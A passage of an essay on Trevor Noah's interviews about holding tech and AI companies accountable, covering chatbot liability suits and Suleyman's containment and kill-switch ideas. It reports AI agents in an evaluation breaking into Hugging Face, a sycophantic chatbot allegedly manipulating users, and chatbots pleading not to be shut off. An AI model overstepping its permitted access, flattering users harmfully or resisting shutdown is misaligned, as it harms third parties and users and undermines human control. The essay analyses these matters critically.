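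Part of the answer is to keep the duty narrow. A forum that lists posts by date doesn't promote any of them, so it would face little legal risk. Yelp has to put its reviews in some order, but that isn't the same as building a feed around one person's weaknesses. Noah's phrase about an algorithm designed for "that one individual" suggests this narrower rule. It would still cover a small app with a personalised feed, which seems fair if the feed is its main product, though Congress could also exempt companies below a certain size.

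### When the product writes its own words

Noah gave his advice to Congress four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he was talking about social media. But his reasoning applies more easily to a chatbot. A chatbot produces its own sentences instead of delivering other people's posts as a feed does, so a company will find it harder to argue that the content came from someone else. At the *Gonzalez* hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 wouldn't protect AI-generated material. His remark wasn't a ruling, and a company could still invoke the law when its chatbot merely repeats a web page.

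People who sue over chatbots therefore tend to treat them as defective products. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two legal groups, including the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it too readily flattered and agreed with users. The claims include wrongful death.

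Florida followed with its own suit on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint runs to more than 80 pages, names Sam Altman personally and asks for up to $10,000 per violation. One of its ten counts is strict liability, which lawyers often use against manufacturers because it doesn't require proof of carelessness. In *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, Fischer reports for the Associated Press that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings. But the Florida Attorney General's Office states in the complaint that it has personal knowledge only of the public statements. It makes the other allegations "upon information and belief", so Florida still has to prove what happened inside the company.

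The best-known early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot. The judge let her product liability claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

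Comparing a chatbot to a car gets difficult here, because a faulty pedal is faulty for every driver, while a chatbot's answers change with the conversation. Its warm and agreeable manner may comfort one lonely person and encourage another to harm himself. The plaintiffs' complaint about flattery addresses this difficulty fairly well, because flattery is a general tendency of the model that a company can measure and reduce before release.

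### When the product acts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

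OpenAI was running the agents itself, in a test, when they attacked. That makes the case for responsibility stronger than in Noah's example of a company that sold a bad car, because a carmaker can blame the driver. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made the same point at his press conference, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, The Wall Street Journal).

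The usual defences also become weaker. Section 230 concerns content from other people, and breaking into a company's computers isn't protected speech. Causation is easier to show because investigators can study what the agents did. The argument is more likely to be about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and took enough care. Bonta called the attack predictable and "only one of 80 known incidents". If many of the others were similar, OpenAI had plenty of warning, but the number means much less if most were trivial. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

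*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something everyone has a right to, such as safety or a clear road. The idea fits Noah's description of businesses that burn everything down if nobody stops them, but it is so broad that judges sometimes distrust it. Oklahoma used this theory to win $465 million from Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, but the state's supreme court threw out the award in 2021.

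Responsibility will be harder to assign when a customer runs the agent. The customer chooses the task, the company builds the model, and another company may supply the software that connects them. Noah's comparison fits this case better, because courts have long divided blame between a car's driver and its maker.

Bonta's record illustrates why Noah told politicians to watch what companies do. In September 2025 he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about protecting children who use ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later he sued over a different danger, so Altman's assurances about children may have been sincere, but Bonta learned little from them about how OpenAI tested its agents.

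State officials have also gone some way towards setting party aside, which was Noah's first piece of advice. Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta is a Democrat. Alabama's Republican attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August, his office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The previous November, 36 attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They agreed that states should keep the power to act, which is easier than agreeing on what a company owes the people it harms.

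Smith complained in 2024 that governments were moving on to regulate AI without having fixed social media, but dozens of states had sued Meta over harm to children seven months earlier, in October 2023. Smith wanted companies, governments and non-profit groups to work on social media together, and he regretted that bruising debates had made it harder to bring them together. The states had stopped waiting for the companies to cooperate, and Smith had told Noah in 2022 that carmakers and Microsoft changed only when somebody forced them to.

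## Who should hold power over AI, and can governments control it?

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, so somebody also has to decide beforehand what an AI company may build and how much risk it may take with other people's lives. Noah discussed this with Sam Altman of OpenAI in December 2023 and with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft in September 2025.

### The man the board could fire

OpenAI was unusual in 2023 because a non-profit board controlled its business and was supposed to put humanity before investors. Fast Company Middle East reported that when an interviewer asked Altman whether the world should trust him, he answered, "You shouldn't", and pointed out that the board could fire him.

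That November the board did fire Altman. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days the company had agreed to take him back and replace most of the board. So the safeguard he had recommended worked only if the staff and the biggest investor accepted the board's decision. Altman seems to have seen a problem, since Axios' *Altman* (2023) reports him saying that the new board's "highest priority" was to improve how OpenAI was governed. He was also open to ending the non-profit's control.

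Noah's interview with Altman came out a week later. The Los Angeles Times' *Sam Altman tells Trevor Noah what he really thinks about his ouster* describes it as amiable throughout. Near the end, Noah said Altman would have a great deal of power over the future. Fortune quotes Noah imploring him to "continue to remember that feeling you had when you were fired", because Altman's technology was going to put many people in a similar position.

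The remark was clever, since Altman had just complained that his own firing was "super unfair", but it appealed to his conscience, which is a weak check on power. Altman could always remember the feeling and still release a product that costs people their jobs, because a competitor would release one anyway. He replied that he had already written himself a note early on the morning after he was fired. In it, he assumed that other people would go through something similar and blame him, and asked what he could learn that would help him "be better" when they did.

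Noah also asked whether AI could be made completely safe. Altman said safety was a balance between risks and benefits, and gave planes and medicines as examples of things people accept even though they sometimes do harm. On this view, society decides how much risk is acceptable.

His examples are better arguments for regulation than for trusting OpenAI. Aviation authorities certify a new type of plane before it carries passengers, and drug regulators require trials before a medicine goes on sale, but no American agency had to approve ChatGPT. Unlike air passengers, who choose to fly, people also can't opt out of the existential risks that Altman told Noah the world had to prevent.

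Altman himself has said that companies shouldn't set the threshold. TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was asked if he trusts himself* reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to write "rules of the road". But in a 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, transcribed by Cockatoo, he said he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a few people or companies, and now expected "a huge up-leveling" instead.

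### Why Suleyman wants containment

In the September 2025 episode of What Now with Trevor Noah, Suleyman explained why he thinks AI will spread power and concentrate it at the same time. The episode shows much more of Noah's own thinking than the Altman interview does. Noah said early on that people can't ignore a technology but can't treat it as inevitable either, "because then we've given ourselves up".

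Suleyman's case for containment starts with social media, which let anyone broadcast. AI agents will let anyone act, he said, by building an app, starting a business or running a campaign at almost no cost. Most of them won't be evil, but they will disagree, and he expects immense conflict if they can all carry out their ideas at the click of a button. Meanwhile the state, which is supposed to keep the peace through a monopoly on force, is getting weaker. He therefore wants to "gently restrict" the spread of the most powerful systems.

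Noah said it is "infinitely harder" for a government to regulate something everyone can do easily than something so difficult that only a few can do it. Suleyman called this "absolutely spot on" and said Noah had put it better than he had.

Good evidence supports the principle. In the 1980s a few chemical companies made most of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and could enforce the agreement by watching a limited number of factories instead of every owner of a fridge or a can of hairspray. It helped that the companies could sell substitutes, whereas an AI company that has spent billions on a powerful model has no obvious substitute to sell.

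### Dominion knew where to go

Noah illustrated the principle with television news. When America had three news networks, he said, people knew whom to hold accountable if a report was wrong. Cable made this harder but not impossible. Dominion, a voting machine company, could sue Fox News for broadcasting false claims about its machines because, as Noah said, "Dominion knew where to go". Online, people may not know who made a claim, where that person is or whether it is a person at all.

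This is one of his best examples. Fox paid Dominion $787.5 million in 2023, and the case made public many messages in which Fox hosts and executives doubted the claims. An anonymous account has no such messages to hand over and probably no money to pay a settlement.

But Noah doesn't mention that Dominion could sue Fox because it had the money for a long legal fight with a large broadcaster, which most people who appear in a false story don't have. He also leaves out that the three networks were easy to hold accountable partly because they decided who got on television. A mistake or prejudice that all three shared could go uncorrected for years, and the people it hurt had nowhere else to tell their side.

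When someone lies anonymously online, there is often still somebody to sue, because the liar usually relies on a well-known platform to find an audience. Noah argued in 2022 that platforms should answer for what their algorithms promote, which would let a future company in Dominion's position sue the platform. He didn't make that argument in this conversation, though it answers much of his own question.

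Suleyman replied that AI will do things as well as say them, which Noah admitted he always forgets. This makes his problem worse, because an agent can do harm by breaking into a bank, whereas a false story does little harm until it has an audience. Investigators can start with a company's records if the agent runs on that company's servers, but there may be no records to request if somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run on their own machines. The model's maker can't withdraw it either.

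### One person as an army

Noah then took up an argument from Suleyman's book, *The Coming Wave*. He said a caveman with a rock could kill one or two people, and that spears, cannons, rockets and the atom bomb followed. AI could create a world where "one person is an army" and somebody in a garage designs a new disease that is hard to cure. Noah added that a state could have done this already but wouldn't have had the incentive.

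The remark about incentives deserved more attention than it got. A government that releases a plague will probably infect its own citizens and invite retaliation. Someone who wants to die, or who expects never to be found, has much less to lose, so most of the ways states deter one another don't work on them.

But to make a disease he has designed, the man in the garage also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills, and a government can make some of those hard to get. For example, it can require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their orders. There are far fewer of those companies than people with access to a chatbot, so Noah's principle may be more useful here than for AI models.

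Suleyman said the large AI developers do a lot to restrict these abilities, but that determined people will acquire them over time. He proposed supporting nation states, because their job is to keep the peace.

### What if people don't trust the state?

Noah said he agreed, but objected that the governments that are supposed to protect people "don't have the trust of the people". He said Americans on both sides of politics don't trust their government, and that he saw the same thing in Britain, the rest of Europe and parts of Africa.

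Noah was right that few people trust the government, at least in America. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 22% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. But party affects trust more than Noah allowed. Americans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House, so an AI regulator could lose support among voters of the party that loses the presidency.

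Low trust in government doesn't always stop regulation from working. People who think little of Congress still board planes that a federal agency has certified. They can see that planes rarely crash. A new AI agency wouldn't have that kind of evidence for years. It would also have to ask people to give things up, such as a useful product, to prevent disasters that might never have happened.

Suleyman answered that people still want peace but are losing confidence in democracy and turning to strongmen. He wanted to keep investing in democratic accountability, with checks and balances on power. But he said AI would strengthen governments as well as individuals, and mentioned surveillance and identity cards in China. He called this "obviously very bad". He then asked "what else are you going to do?" in a world where individuals could make lethal pathogens, and said the answer was unclear.

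This was a remarkable statement from the head of Microsoft AI because it comes close to accepting mass surveillance in exchange for containment. Noah, who grew up under apartheid surveillance, was unusually well placed to challenge it, but after a break he asked about a kill switch instead.

His objection has a harder version that neither man discussed. People may have good reasons to distrust their government, and a government that can contain AI can also keep the best systems for its own police and army. Giving such a government more power over AI could increase their distrust.

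### The trouble with a few

If, as Noah's principle holds, a few operators are easier to regulate than millions, a government that wants control has a reason to prefer a few. His principle therefore favours the concentration of power that he distrusts. He has said that people's real fear about AI is of companies and employers, and he expects companies to resist regulation.

Suleyman compared the most dangerous AI abilities to nuclear power, saying that nobody can just take a billion dollars and build a plant. Requiring a licence for advanced AI might well be sensible, but it would also suit his employer, Microsoft, because a licence, like liability, would be less of a burden for Microsoft than for a start-up. That advantage doesn't make Suleyman insincere, since he published his worries about these dangers before he joined Microsoft, but it does mean that somebody without a stake in the outcome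 should decide who gets a licence.

Having only a few companies in an industry also doesn't guarantee that regulators will control them. Boeing, Noah's example of an accountable company, is one of only two firms that make most of the world's large airliners. Yet American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because the company had the expertise. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. AI regulators would probably depend even more on the companies' engineers.

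Noah also likes what happens when AI spreads. He told Suleyman about a group in India that uses it to predict which houses a flood will hit. He also described Kenyan farmers who get planting advice on basic phones and, as he remembered it, have raised their output by around 90%. Containment needn't end these uses, because a farmer can use a model without owning a copy. But then a foreign company can raise the price or switch the service off, and the farmer's own government may be able to do little about it.

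The idea of a few accountable operators has a weakness, because most governments would have to trust Washington or Beijing to regulate those operators. Brad Smith's reassurance to the French minister about data centres does not help a country that has no large ones.

The least bad answer is probably to accept that a few companies will run the most powerful models, and to divide the job of watching them among courts, independent testers, journalists and rival governments. These groups will sometimes get in each other's way, but a company would find it much harder to win them all over than to win over a single licensing office.

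### Could anyone switch it off?

When Noah asked what would make Suleyman hit a kill switch, Suleyman named four abilities:

- improving itself by changing its own code
- setting its own goals
- acquiring its own resources
- acting autonomously

He said a system combining all four abilities would be so powerful that in five to ten years it might take "military grade intervention" to stop it. He wanted companies and governments to audit these abilities, and said that what to regulate was not "up for debate".

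He was too confident about that. He conceded that it is technically tricky to tell dangerous self-improvement from the harmless kind, and companies and regulators are likely to disagree about the difference. Engineers already use AI to write code for new AI systems, so somebody has to decide how little of that work people can check before the system counts as improving itself.

Suleyman's list describes a catastrophe well enough, but a regulator that waits for all four signs could also step in too late. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they showed how much trouble autonomous systems can cause during a test. An attack like that doesn't require an AI that rewrites its own code.

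Noah asked whether people could just turn off the electricity and go "back to candles for a while", though he worried that it was a dumb question. Suleyman replied that AI runs in data centres, which are physical places, so people should keep the switches physical too. He thought the difficult part was recognising when to act and deciding together to do it, and said the world had five to ten years to work out who would be involved.

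Shutting down one data centre does little to stop an AI model that somebody has copied to another. It could also cut off the hospitals, banks and airlines that depend on that data centre, the same services the AI had taken control of in Noah's scenario. Whoever ordered a shutdown would need to be very sure that it wouldn't do more harm than it prevented. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

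Noah then asked what rights people would have to turn an AI off. Suleyman took this as a question about the AI's own rights. He said the idea that an AI could suffer and deserve protection was "absurd", and that he didn't even want to discuss it. Noah agreed "on a logical level", but admitted that he sometimes asks his chatbots whether they are all right.

Noah was joking, but he had a serious political point. He said some people have AI girlfriends and boyfriends, and others rely on AI to help a relative with dementia. Many of them will refuse to give it up if told to, whatever they think of their leaders. Suleyman replied that strong feelings don't give a toy moral rights. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Noah's point, because users can campaign against a shutdown without a theory of machine consciousness.

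Something similar had happened a month earlier, in August 2025, when OpenAI removed the flattering GPT-4o from ChatGPT and brought it back for paying customers within days after users protested. It retired the model in February 2026 despite further protests. So users' attachment can delay a shutdown without preventing it. A six-month delay could matter much more with a dangerous chatbot than with one that is merely old.

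Suleyman said his own products should never plead with a user not to turn them off, but that he couldn't take responsibility for what other developers make. He called this a collective action problem. That is a good argument for a law, because a company that makes its chatbot easy to abandon may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Governments in late 2026

Suleyman told Noah that regulation is "just the sculpture of technologies", by which he meant chipping away at the harmful parts in everyone's interest. He said that no company or researcher can take responsibility for the whole, so people need governments more than ever. As in his interview with Smith, Noah didn't ask which rules Microsoft would accept.

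Noah has since discussed power with guests from outside the AI companies. Within three weeks of Suleyman's episode, What Now? with Trevor Noah featured Kara Swisher on "Tech, Power" and Bernie Sanders on "Who Owns America?" In April 2026 Noah spoke to the political scientist Ian Bremmer about who is running the world, and to Dex Hunter-Torricke, whom the programme describes as having spent years behind the scenes with powerful people in technology. Noah evidently thinks the subject deserves hours of his programme, but we can't tell from his choice of guests which of their answers he accepts.

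By October 2026, the US federal government had settled for Donald Trump's voluntary AI safety accord, which Jon Stewart mocked on *The Daily Show*, according to IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026). A voluntary accord is easiest to arrange when it involves only a few companies. But a company can usually leave one without breaking the law, and it has most reason to leave when safety becomes expensive.

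California has gone further with a law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. This is close to Noah's principle, because the law regulates a few large companies and mostly leaves small developers alone. But fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which companies of that size can easily afford. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is a bigger threat, but it came four months after the attack.

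Noah was right to doubt governments, though trust wasn't the only problem. The federal government could have written binding rules for a handful of known companies, but it asked them for promises instead. Rules like California's also depend less on trust, because people who believe neither OpenAI nor the governor can compare a company's published safety plan with what it does. They would still need an independent inspector to examine the company, which the company can refuse under a voluntary accord.
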